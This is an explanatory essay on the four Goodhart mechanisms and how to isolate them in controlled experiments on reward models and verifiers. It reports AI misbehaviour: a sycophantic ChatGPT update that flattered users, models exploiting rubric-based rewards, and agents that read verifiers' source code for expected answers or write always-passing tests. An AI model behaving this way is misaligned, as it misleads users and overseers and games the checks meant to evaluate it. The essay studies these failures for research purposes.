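# Isolating regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart effects in controlled experiments

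## The four ways a proxy fails, and what grounding in outcomes means

A Goodhart effect occurs when someone optimises a measure that stands in for what they want, and doing so makes the measure a less reliable guide to that goal. This is common in machine learning because most of what people want from an AI system, such as helpful advice, is too slow or expensive to measure at every training step, so developers train on a substitute.

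In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that had been trained with a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. According to the company's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy, and it launched the update. The model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them to make impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company thought that several changes together had probably weakened the main reward signal, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

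The true goal, G, is the quantity the designer wants to increase, which here was real help to the user. The proxy, M, is the score the optimiser receives instead. G cannot be measured directly in a commercial product, but in an experiment the researcher can define G, hide it from the optimiser and plot it alongside M. The proxy-goal gap is the rise in M minus the rise in G, on a common scale. This gap can widen while G is still improving, so it covers more than "reward hacking", which the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses for optimisation that raises the proxy and degrades the true objective.

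Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who, writing about monetary policy in 1975, said that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its familiar wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

### The four mechanisms

Neither wording explains why the regularity collapses. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed at least four reasons in the online post *Goodhart Taxonomy*. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) then gave a small model of each. It imagines a regulator who cares about G but can see only the proxy M, and so keeps only the states of the world where M is at or above a threshold c. Raising c means selecting harder on the proxy.

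Random error in the proxy is enough to cause regressional Goodhart. The model is M = G + X, where M is the proxy score, G is the true value and X is random error. Cases that score above a high threshold usually have both a high G and a positive error, so their G is above average but predictably lower than their M. If G and X are independent and normal, with mean zero and equal variance, a case with a score of 4 has an expected true value of 2. Garrabrant's example is height as a proxy for basketball ability. Height does help, but the best player may be 6′3″, and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably be worse. Garrabrant considers this the most benign of the four effects and also the hardest to avoid. When it is the only effect present, the highest scorer is still the best choice.

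In extremal Goodhart, the relationship between the proxy M and the goal G holds over the ordinary range and breaks outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The designer may have fitted too simple a formula, omitting terms that are negligible in the observed range but dominate beyond it. Or the relationship itself may change, so that G equals M + x up to some point a and M + y above it. For example, selecting taller basketball players works over the ordinary range of heights, but selecting for extreme height would pick Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, who reached 8′11″ because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk.

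Garrabrant also gives a geometric version. Let M and G be two correlated normal variables, restricted to points inside a large disc around the average. If we draw a few points and keep the one with the highest M, its G will tend to be high too. With enough draws, the point we keep will be at the very edge of the disc in the M direction, where G is only average, even though M and G are correlated among ordinary points. Removing the disc's boundary eliminates the extremal effect but not the regressional one.

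So far the regulator has only chosen among existing cases, which is selection. Causal Goodhart requires intervention, which means acting to change M. If G causes M, or if some third thing causes both, a person can raise M without affecting G. Garrabrant's example is someone who wants to be taller, notices that basketball players are tall, and takes up basketball. Height is the goal here and basketball skill the proxy, the reverse of the other examples. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three causal structures, according to where the regulator intervenes. In principle, there is a clean test for the effect, because it vanishes if one samples cases that already have a high M instead of forcing M up. When writing the post, Garrabrant could not think of a good example from AI.

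Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with a different goal and some knowledge of the proxy. The agent makes M high in cases that serve its own goal, which breaks the earlier relationship between M and G. For example, aspiring professional players lie about their height. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two cases. In the first, which is the situation behind Campbell's law in social statistics, the agent's aims conflict with the regulator's from the start. In the second, which they call a cobra effect, the regulator's own incentive prompts the agent to act. The name comes from the story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British bounty on dead ones. In both cases the agent works through the other mechanisms, by worsening the noise, steering towards extremes or tampering with causes. The adversarial category is therefore defined by who produces the failure, and the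 statistics may look the same as in the other categories. The agent can also arise within the system doing the optimizing. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) argues that any search through a rich enough space of programs will find some that implement adversarial strategies.

Real cases can be hard to classify. The ChatGPT failure would be causal if agreeable answers earned ratings without helping anyone. It would be extremal if warmth and helpfulness went together at ordinary levels, but training pushed warmth past the point where they did. OpenAI's account is consistent with both. Manheim and Garrabrant write that the forms often occur together. Demski and Garrabrant are unsure whether a system that seizes control of its own reward is an extremal failure, a causal one, or a fifth kind.

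### How training puts pressure on a proxy

Much of the experimental evidence comes from language models and uses terms from their training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer is scored, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets its scores indirectly from people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between answers and train a second model, called the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they optimise the first model against the reward model's predictions, which serve as the proxy.

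Companies usually combine several such signals with different weights, and each can contain preferences that nobody intended. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one such preference. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality tended to score the outputs with those words higher. The habit then spread to conversations where that personality was switched off.

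Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a verifier, a program or model that marks an answer right or wrong. It suits tasks such as mathematics and coding, where an answer can be compared with a known solution or code can be run. Verifiers still accept some wrong answers (false positives) and reject some right ones (false negatives).

The simplest way to optimize for a proxy is best-of-n sampling, which requires no training. It draws n answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This only selects among answers the model could already produce, and a larger n means more optimization pressure.

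Researchers compare pressure across methods using KL divergence, which measures how far a model's outputs have moved from where they started. It is the average, over outputs sampled from the new model, of the logarithm of each output's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. It is zero if nothing has changed, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. If someone keeps only answers from a region that the original model reaches 1% of the time, the divergence is −log(0.01), about 4.6 nats. In RLHF, the developer often adds a penalty for divergence, so the algorithm maximises the average of M minus β times the KL divergence. A smaller β lets the model move further from the original to increase the score.

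Many papers give the divergence for best-of-n as log(n) − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.2 nats for n = 64. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this is only an upper bound. For a model with two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats, however many samples one draws. The formula is close when every individual answer is improbable, as with long texts, and n is not too large. Plots that use it for short answers can therefore overstate the optimization pressure.

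The divergence grows slowly with n. In an explainer on the mathematics of Goodhart's law, written with models like GPT-3 in mind, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats, in settings such as summarisation, before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need around 60,000 samples per answer to reach 10 nats. OpenAI also cautioned that the two methods can have different effects at the same divergence, because best-of-n achieves more per nat when the divergence is small.

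### Five forms of outcome grounding

Outcome grounding means scoring behaviour, wholly or in part, by its observed outcomes instead of by a prediction or impression of them. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) makes a general case for it, contrasting grounded rewards with what it calls human prejudgement, where an expert rates a proposed action before the system takes it. Its main objection to prejudgement is that a system cannot discover strategies that its raters undervalue. This differs from Goodhart's concern, because a reward could remove that limit and still leave a gap between proxy and goal.

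A designer can bring outcomes in at several points:

- Replace the proxy by the outcome. A language tutor earns its reward from the student's exam results, and no one rates the lessons.
- Mix the two. The reward is a weighted sum of a predicted score and an observed result, and the weight decides how much a high prediction can make up for a poor result.
- Check against the outcome at intervals. The optimiser goes on training on M alone, and the designer uses the observed result to decide when to stop or roll back.
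- Relabel fresh behaviour and retrain the proxy. The designer collects what the system does now, labels it by how it turned out, and fits the reward model again. Silver and Sutton sketch something close to this, a reward function that user feedback keeps correcting during learning.
- Ask evaluators only after the outcome is known. The score is still a human judgement, but it comes from someone who has eaten the cake and not from an expert reading the recipe.

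The line between grounded and ungrounded signals is not always clear. Silver and Sutton include "likes" among the grounded signals that come from the world. By that standard, ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings were already grounded, yet they may have helped make the model sycophantic. The timing of an observation matters at least as much as who makes it. A user who rates advice on the spot has read it but not yet acted on it, so the rating is closer to an impression than to an outcome.

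A check also has to be independent of the proxy's flaws. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training runs in which models learned to exploit their reward. These models did worse on benchmarks from the same domain than models trained on a clean reward, but some lost very little on Arena-Hard, a general test in which a language model compares pairs of answers. The paper's hypothesis is that the exploits happened to match that judge's preferences. A developer who relied on Arena-Hard for interval checks would have seen little sign of the problem.

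### Why one remedy need not fit all four

Grounding adds a measurement, and its effect on each mechanism should depend on what that measurement captures. The benefit could be small when the proxy's only flaw is random noise, because outcomes are noisy too (a single exam, one week of sleep data), and replacing one random error with another helps only if the new one is smaller. Combining two scores with independent errors should work better, because the errors partly cancel. An independent check gives an unbiased estimate of how good the selected case is, but does not by itself find a better one.

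Grounding in outcomes looks more promising for extremal failures, because outcomes observed in the extreme region show the collapse that the proxy missed. But Demski and Garrabrant warn that this kind of failure can arrive sharply and with little warning, so occasional checks may catch it too late. Retraining the proxy on fresh behaviour would extend the range over which it is accurate, provided that the new labels arrive before the optimiser has moved beyond that range.

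Whether grounding in outcomes helps with causal failures depends largely on whether the optimiser can affect the outcome measure directly. Practising the exam format raises the exam result as well as the tutor's predicted score, but may teach no Spanish. Adversarial failures are worse because the adversary adapts. Demski and Garrabrant point out that adversaries have reason to wait until testing is over before manipulating anything, so a grounded score collected during the test could look excellent. These are all predictions from the definitions, and an experiment could overturn any of them.

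Even a careful study of "Goodhart's law" as a whole cannot show which mechanism an intervention reduced. Suppose that noise and an extremal breakdown each contribute five points to a ten-point gap, and that grounding the reward cuts the gap to five. Grounding may have removed one mechanism completely and left the other alone, or it may have halved both. These two effects would lead to different results in the next system, where the mechanisms will contribute in different proportions.

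Some of the theory has the same limitation by construction. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives an exact expression for the true reward lost by optimising a proxy, but it uses a single residual for the whole discrepancy between the two, so it cannot separate the sources. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) likewise treats the law as one effect, a decline in true performance past a critical point, and proposes a way to quantify it. In a comment under the LessWrong post of the same name, one reader objected that this misses the central problem. The reader argued that if a proxy M is within ε of the true goal G everywhere, maximising M lands within 2ε of the best achievable G, so nothing terrible can happen, whereas the standard disasters involve proxies that are not even roughly right once the optimiser leaves familiar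 territory. The 2ε bound is correct, and it suggests that a guarantee for small errors may not carry over to a proxy that fails in unfamiliar territory.

Demski and Garrabrant expect the four forms to appear in roughly this order as optimisation gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. They caution that solving some of the forms does not mean one has beaten Goodhart's law. If the ordering is right, a trial that grounds its reward in outcomes but optimises gently will mostly test how well grounding deals with noise.

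## How to build an experiment in which only one mechanism can act

An experiment on a single mechanism starts with candidates whose true value, G, the researcher knows. Suppose the candidates are 10,000 lesson plans for a Spanish tutor, each taught to a simulated pupil whose memory the researcher has programmed. G is the number of words the pupil still remembers a month later. The proxy, M, is the score a model gives each plan after reading it. The researcher sets the optimisation pressure by changing the number of plans drawn in best-of-n, the number of training steps, or the size of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. In one arm of the experiment, the optimiser receives only M, while in the other it also receives an outcome, such as the pupil's result on a 20-word test at the end of the lesson.

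The grounded arm would win by definition if it could optimise G itself, the number of words remembered after a month. Its outcome measure therefore has to differ from G by being late, partial or noisy, as real outcome measurements are.

The smallest useful design has four cells, with the mechanism on or off and grounding on or off. Suppose that without grounding, the proxy-goal gap is 2 points with the mechanism off and 10 with it on, and that with grounding, the gap is 1 point with the mechanism off and 3 with it on. The mechanism then adds 8 points without grounding and 2 with it, so grounding removes 6 of the 8 points. A researcher who ran only the two cells with the mechanism on would see grounding reduce the gap by 7 points, and couldn't tell that 1 of those points is a reduction that also occurs with the mechanism off.

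In a numerical simulation, the researcher defines G directly. With language models, a common substitute is a gold reward, a fixed scoring model that stands in for the true goal, as in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's 2023 work on overoptimised reward models. CHERRL, the test environment in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, builds the proxy from the goal. One language-model judge gives an answer a clean score. Another looks for a single planted feature, such as self-praise, and M is the clean score plus a bonus α if the feature is present. Because the software logs the two parts separately, researchers can see how much of any rise in M came from the feature. CHERRL is the closest existing design to the template, although its clean score comes from a flawed judge and it has no arm with outcome grounding. It isolates one bias, but that bias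 is not tied to any one of the four mechanisms.

### A switch and a signature for each mechanism

For each mechanism, the researcher needs a way to turn it on, a way to keep the other three from acting, and a prediction of how G will change as the pressure increases.

| Mechanism | Switch | What to hold off | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Add random error to M, independent of G and with light tails | Limits on the pool that matter at high M; editing of candidates; knowledge of the errors | G keeps rising with pressure, but by less than M |
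| Extremal | Reverse the relation between M and G beyond a threshold | Random error; editing of candidates; knowledge of the threshold | G rises, then falls once the optimiser passes the threshold |
| Causal | Let the optimiser raise M by a route that does not affect G | Random error; values of M beyond the natural range; another agent with its own goal | A gap appears under intervention and vanishes under selection |
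| Adversarial | Plant a flaw and vary whether the optimiser can find it or knows about it | Differences between the arms in the flaw, the proxy's accuracy or the search budget | The size of the gap depends on access to the flaw, at equal pressure |

The regressional condition requires an error distribution with light tails, such as a normal distribution, so that very large errors are extremely rare. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises mathematical results showing that selection above a high threshold stays useful when G has a heavier tail than the error, but becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail gets heavier relative to G's. An error distribution with too heavy a tail can therefore make G fall at high pressure, which looks just like an extremal failure.

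For the extremal condition, Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for. Their simple formula for a change of regime sets G = M + x up to a threshold a and G = M + y above it. This does not produce the signature in the table, because even if y is smaller than x, G drops only once, at a, and then rises with M again. To make G fall steadily, the researcher has to reverse the slope, for example by setting G = M up to a and G = 2a − M beyond it.

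The source of the break also determines which data can reveal it. If the proxy omits a term that is tiny at ordinary values, very precise data from the ordinary range could in principle reveal it, but a new relation that begins at *a* can be detected only with observations from beyond *a*.

To test for a causal failure, the researcher compares candidates that already have a score of m with candidates whose score someone has raised to m. In the notation of causal inference, this means comparing E[G | M = m], the average true value of candidates found with that score, with E[G | do(M = m)], the average after someone sets the score to m. M should match G exactly in the natural pool, because otherwise noise would produce a gap between them under selection too.

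Manheim and Garrabrant describe interventions on M itself, on a variable between G and M, and on a shared cause of both. A teacher who alters grades changes only M. This is the cleanest intervention because its effect on G is zero by construction. A teacher who trains general test-taking skills acts on a shared cause of two test scores, which weakens the correlation between them but need not make the overall result worse.

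The distinction between best-of-n as selection and reinforcement learning as intervention is not clear-cut. With a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal end point of reinforcement learning is the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(M/β) and then rescaled, which is a soft form of selection among answers the model could already give. Best-of-n can also pick up a causal flaw. If the starting model occasionally pads its answers, best-of-n with a large enough n will pick the padded ones. Editing a finished answer and scoring it again is a cleaner intervention.

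To switch the adversarial effect on or off, a researcher can give two optimisers the same flawed proxy but describe the proxy to only one of them. *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests a similar defence, which is to keep a proxy secret from adversaries that are not superintelligent. Alternatively, the researcher can vary whether search can reach the flaw, for example by rewarding either a word the model often uses or one it almost never uses. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of adversarial Goodhart also requires the agent to have a goal of its own. A model that finds a flaw by trial and error has no such goal that the researcher can identify, so experiments with planted flaws fit the adversarial label only loosely.

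Several mechanisms can act at once in a real system, and one may change the effect of another. A factorial design, which runs every combination of settings, can measure these interactions. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) used one with two levels each of reward density, alignment with the true objective, and complexity. Running the 8 combinations in 5 environments with 15 random seeds each took 600 runs. High alignment reduced the frequency of reward hacking by about 31% and dense rewards by about 19%, and the two together reduced it by a further 7.6%. But "alignment" here covers every way the proxy can differ from the goal, so the results cannot be divided among the four mechanisms. Crossing four mechanism switches with a grounding switch would take 32 combinations, or 480 runs in a single environment with 15 seeds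 each.

### Checking that the switch worked

If G does not fall when the researcher plants a flaw, the proxy may be robust, or the optimiser may never have found the flaw. A manipulation check distinguishes these cases. CHERRL trained Qwen3-4B in eight settings, and no hacking emerged in two of them. One of these two settings rewarded blessing phrases in an instruction-following task. The model could produce such phrases, and did so in 98.67% of 300 trials when asked. The researchers suggest that the behaviour was too rare in that domain for training to find it. The check should therefore measure how often the model shows the feature unprompted before training, as well as whether it can do so on request.

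A researcher can also measure the reward's flaws before training starts. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small coding models on 250 programming tasks. One arm was rewarded for passing each task's original tests and the other for passing a much larger set of extra tests. Zhang first drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and recorded how often the original tests accepted a program that the extra tests rejected. This rate predicted which tasks would produce false positives during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

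The measure of G needs checking too. In Zhang's main model, 2,821 programs earned reward on the original tests but failed the extra tests. An audit of all of them confirmed only about 48% as wrong, so relying on the extra tests alone would have given about twice as many false positives as the audit could confirm. Many of the other programs had failed for reasons such as defective extra tests or invalid inputs. Earlier versions of the audit rules had put the confirmed share at 69% and then 60%.

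Negative controls show what would have happened without the mechanism. The most obvious is an arm without the flaw, and it can change the conclusion. In CHERRL's healthcare task, the untrained model scored 42.8 on the HealthBench benchmark. Training raised the score to 47.4 without any planted bias and to 44.4 with a planted preference for certain words. The control therefore shows that this bias lowered the score by 3 points, even though the biased model improved on the untrained one. With a planted preference for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1.

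Zhang also used the untrained models as a control. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from the untrained models contained the same wrong output at least as often as those from the trained models for 9 of 11 recurring errors. This suggests that the reward mostly selected existing mistakes rather than introducing new ones.

Another control replaces the reward with random numbers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes an experiment by Shao and colleagues in which random rewards improved the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. With random rewards, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause. Without this control, someone testing a noisy verifier on the Qwen model could easily attribute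 the improvement to the signal remaining in the verifier's rewards.

### Separating grounding from better labels

Adding outcomes to a reward usually gives the optimiser more labels and the old proxy less weight, and the new labels may be more accurate. Any of these changes could reduce the gap between the proxy and the goal, even if using outcomes had no effect of its own.

The number of labels is the easiest to control. If the grounded arm receives 1,000 outcomes, the other arm should receive 1,000 extra impressions. Zhang's comparison lacked this control. There were about 3 original tests per task and about 105 extra tests, so we can't tell whether the kind of test or the number of tests made the difference. Both arms also ran the code, so neither relied purely on impressions.

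To match accuracy, the researcher can add noise to the more accurate measure before comparing the two. Suppose G has a variance of 1 and the proxy M adds independent noise, also with a variance of 1. The correlation between M and G is then 1/√2, or about 0.71. An outcome measure whose noise has a variance of only 0.25 has a correlation of about 0.89 with G, and adding further noise with a variance of 0.75 lowers that to 0.71. If grounding still helps at high pressure, its advantage must come from where or how its errors occur, because it is no more accurate than the proxy on the starting pool.

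For a verifier that only marks answers right or wrong, a natural quantity to match is J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. In Gupta and Joshi's notation, ρ⁺ is the false-positive rate and ρ⁻ the false-negative rate, so J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. The expected reward is ρ⁺ for a wrong answer and ρ⁺ + J for a right one, so J is the average advantage of being right. Very different verifiers can have the same J. For example, J is 0.3 for a verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, and also for one that accepts 40% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones.

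Verifiers with the same J can produce different results. The survey reviews code-generation experiments by Rad and colleagues in which training with J = 0.3 reached a score of 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for a clean verifier. The arms should therefore match on both error rates where possible.

Matching on accuracy also applies only at the start of the experiment. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier whose true-negative rate, the share of wrong answers it rejects, fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the models producing the answers got stronger. Rematching the arms during optimisation would erase this kind of change, which an experiment on extremal or adversarial failure is meant to measure.

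That leaves the weight on the old proxy. If the grounded reward is half M and half outcome, the optimiser has less reason to raise M, and the gap may shrink for that reason alone. A control for this is to shuffle the outcomes, so that each candidate receives the result of another candidate chosen at random. The weights and the distribution of outcomes stay the same, but the outcomes no longer carry any information about the candidate. It also helps to compare the arms at the same rise in M, as well as at the same number of samples or training steps. A full comparison then has four arms:

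- the original proxy alone
- the proxy plus extra impressions, matched in number and accuracy to the outcomes
- the proxy plus outcomes
- the proxy plus shuffled outcomes.

### Why answer length fits several labels

The main difficulty with the four-way division is that one behaviour can fit several mechanisms. Suppose a developer trains a model on a score that favours long answers, and the answers get longer without getting better. At least three accounts are plausible:

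- **Regressional:** Among ordinary drafts, length has nothing to do with quality. Some drafts happen to be longer and score higher for it, so length acts as an error in M.
- **Extremal:** Longer drafts are better up to a point, because they contain detail the reader needs. Beyond that point extra text wastes the reader's time, but the score keeps rising.
- **Causal:** Writers who know more tend to write more, so length and quality go together in natural drafts. Padding makes an answer longer but adds no knowledge.

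*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* classifies verbosity as a "feature-level" exploit, along with sycophancy and formatting tricks, because the reward depends on surface features. All three accounts of verbosity place the flaw there, so this classification doesn't distinguish between them.

Manheim and Garrabrant's models explain why the labels overlap. Suppose that M depends on G and on another variable X, here length, which the designer has ignored. If the designer only selects, X behaves like extra noise when its distribution resembles that of the error the designer already expected, but it produces an extremal failure when it is distributed differently or has a nonlinear effect. If the designer changes X directly, the same oversight produces a causal failure. If an agent changes X in response to an incentive, the result is a cobra effect, which is adversarial.

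A researcher can distinguish the three accounts of length by measuring G for natural drafts of ordinary length, much longer natural drafts, and padded versions of the ordinary drafts. If length is only noise, it will be unrelated to G among the ordinary drafts. If the failure is extremal, G will rise with length among the ordinary drafts but be lower in the very long ones. If it is causal, G will keep rising with length in natural drafts, but the padded drafts will be no better than the originals. The results could also be mixed, for example if length helps up to 400 words in natural drafts but padding never helps. Whether verbosity is extremal or causal would then depend on how the optimiser lengthened the answers, so the label would apply to the experimental condition rather than to verbosity in general.

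Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) run into this problem in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* when they apply the four labels to finished examples. They use Terminal-Wrench, a collection of records of AI agents solving command-line tasks, and match several of its 11 exploit categories to a mechanism. They classify hollow implementations (2,243 records) as extremal, reading the verifier's source code to extract the expected answers as adversarial, and exploiting a loophole in a constraint as causal.

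However, the paper's examples put very similar behaviour under different labels. Writing trivial tests that always pass is labelled extremal when an agent was told to maximise test coverage, while writing tests that pass but do not reflect careful development is labelled causal when an agent was told to add unit tests. The paper is mainly about a detector, and it includes only a short discussion of the mapping, with no experiment to test it. Nobody varied the optimisation pressure or compared selection with intervention, and the hacks in the data came from agents that had been prompted to hack. The labels are reasonable hypotheses about each category, but the records alone cannot confirm them.

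### Fronsdal's alternative division

One response to the overlap is to change the categories. In *A Model of Goodhart's Law*, a project for a Stanford class on AI alignment, Fronsdal argues that "adversarial" does not belong beside the other three categories, because an adversary can use any of them. Fronsdal instead lists four mechanisms by which a proxy fails: regressional, extremal, tampering and generalisation. Each can arise naively, when an agent is honestly trying to raise the proxy, or adversarially, when an agent uses the proxy to pursue a conflicting goal.

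The definitions depend on optimisation efficiency, which is the cosine of the angle between the gradients of M and G during training. Each gradient is the direction in which small changes to the model raise that quantity fastest. Optimisation efficiency is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and negative if a small step along M's gradient lowers G.

- **Regressional:** The efficiency is below 1.
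- **Extremal:** The efficiency is negative over some stretch of training.
- **Tampering:** The agent can influence some variable in the environment that raises either the proxy or the goal while lowering the other or leaving it unchanged.
- **Generalisation:** A variable has the same kind of effect, but something other than the agent changes it, as when a model moves from a simulation to the real world.

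This makes adversarial behaviour a separate factor, so a researcher can test the same tampering flaw with and without an agent that has a conflicting goal. The generalisation category also suggests a useful control, in which the researcher changes the environment without optimising anything and checks whether the proxy still fails.

The formal definitions are less helpful for telling noise from a changed relation, because both use the same number. Regressional failure means an efficiency below 1 and extremal failure means a negative efficiency, so every extremal failure is also regressional. In Fronsdal's own demonstration, a small neural network with 50 hidden neurons trained on 10 noisy data points. After 10 epochs (passes through the data), the error on new data began to rise while the training error kept falling. The angle between the gradients passed 90 degrees at about the same time,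 so Fronsdal calls this extremal. But the network was fitting random noise, and Fronsdal elsewhere describes the regressional mechanism as the gap between training and test performance, so the same result could also be called regressional. Measuring the angle shows when optimisation starts to do harm, but to find the cause, the researcher still needs to run the training again without the noise.

A small cosine is also hard to interpret in a large model. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has mean 0 and variance 1/d, so in high dimensions they are almost always nearly perpendicular. Fronsdal therefore looks for a stretch of clearly negative values rather than relying on what happens at the very end of training. Fronsdal also leaves open whether naive and adversarial failures can be reliably told apart, and calls for simulations of the separate mechanisms.

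### What to report

Existing experiments are hard to compare because researchers report them differently. Gupta and Joshi propose a protocol for studies that train models with verifiers, and most of it applies to any experiment on Goodhart effects.

The protocol's most important item is an oracle reward, a trusted measure of the true goal, reported beside the training reward because the training reward alone can be badly misleading. In one run that treated a model's own majority answer as correct, the reward kept rising even though its accuracy dropped from roughly 80% to 48% in some 260 steps. The protocol also calls for results from both the best and the final checkpoint, since G may peak early and then collapse.

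Researchers should also repeat each run with several random seeds. When Li and colleagues trained a model against a flawed judge, training collapsed for 5 of 10 seeds, so a single run could have suggested either that collapse occurs or that it doesn't. Even with several seeds, statistical tests are limited. Zhang's study used five paired seeds, which allow only 32 combinations of signs for the differences, so an exact one-sided test cannot give a p-value below about 0.031.

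The protocol also requires more than one model family. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and the random-reward result shows that these models can behave unusually. CHERRL has the same limitation, but Zhang repeated the experiment with a DeepSeek and a Llama model.

Studies should also report the verifier's false-positive and false-negative rates separately, measured on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. They should include baselines with random rewards and with rewards for format alone, use benchmarks newer than the model, and break results down by problem. In one case the survey cites, three models together lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems during training and gained it for only 0.7%, yet their average accuracy did not fall.

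The record of an experiment on outcome grounding also needs to include the relation between M and G in the starting pool, the amount of optimisation pressure in each arm, the number of outcome labels, and the delay before each outcome arrived.

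## What an overoptimisation curve can and cannot tell apart

Much of the later work with gold rewards builds on one experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). They trained language models against learned proxies and measured how well the models met the true goal as optimisation pressure increased. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project and defined the true goal, G, as that model's score.

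A GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters generated pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the researchers labelled the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They made 100,000 of these comparisons, set aside 10% for validation, and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised against each proxy by best-of-n, with n up to 60,000, or by reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

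### The two fitted laws

Both laws use d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. R is the gain in gold score, in standard deviations:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets how fast the gold score climbs, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. (This β is not the KL penalty coefficient.) The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and the reinforcement learning curve at d = exp(α/β − 1).

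Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula still fitted. The reinforcement learning formula is less satisfactory near zero, where its slope is infinite, but the alternative they tried with a finite slope extrapolated worse.

Larger proxies had a smaller β under both methods. Under reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every proxy size. More labels also helped above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that number, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and training four times on the same comparisons did not help. A larger policy (the model being optimised) started with a better gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same divergence.

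### Reading mechanisms into the coefficients

Gao and colleagues interpreted these coefficients using Manheim and Garrabrant's four categories. If the proxy's only error were independent normal noise, the gold score would rise by a fixed fraction of the proxy's rise. The proxy scores grew roughly in proportion to d, so the researchers took the difference between the proxy's slope and α as the amount of regressional Goodhart.

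Since such noise cannot make the gold score fall, they attributed β mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which a high proxy score becomes a weaker sign of a high gold score as the policy's answers move away from those the proxy was trained on. On this reading, larger proxies have a smaller β because they are more robust.

Causal effects would look like regressional ones on an overoptimisation curve. If the proxy has learned to reward length, selecting long answers can raise the proxy score without improving the answers, much as selecting for noise does. The researchers expected no adversarial effects because they thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy strategically. They warned that the laws might not hold for models that could.

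This interpretation of the curve is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. No run added a known amount of noise, deliberately broke the relationship between proxy and true reward at high scores, or compared naturally long answers with padded ones. The researchers acknowledged that noise outside their assumptions, which would include heavy-tailed noise, could also explain the decline. A causal flaw could also contribute to β if padding is harmless in small amounts but makes long answers worse.

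α is also hard to interpret because the proxy's slope depends on its units. Gao and colleagues rescaled the proxy scores after the experiments so that their confidence matched the gold model's on a validation set. If the errors were normal, this rescaling would already shrink the proxy scores by about the right amount, removing much of the difference in slopes that was supposed to measure the noise. They also found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, and a straight line fitted poorly.

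Later theory explains the initial climb without reference to the proxy's flaws. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) models the gold scores of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. It proves that no policy within a divergence of K can raise the average gold score by more than σ√(2K), which is √2·σd. The square-root shape thus comes from selecting among normally distributed scores. If the proxy's errors are also normal and its correlation with the gold score is 0.71, the gold score under best-of-n should climb at about 0.71 times the maximum rate.

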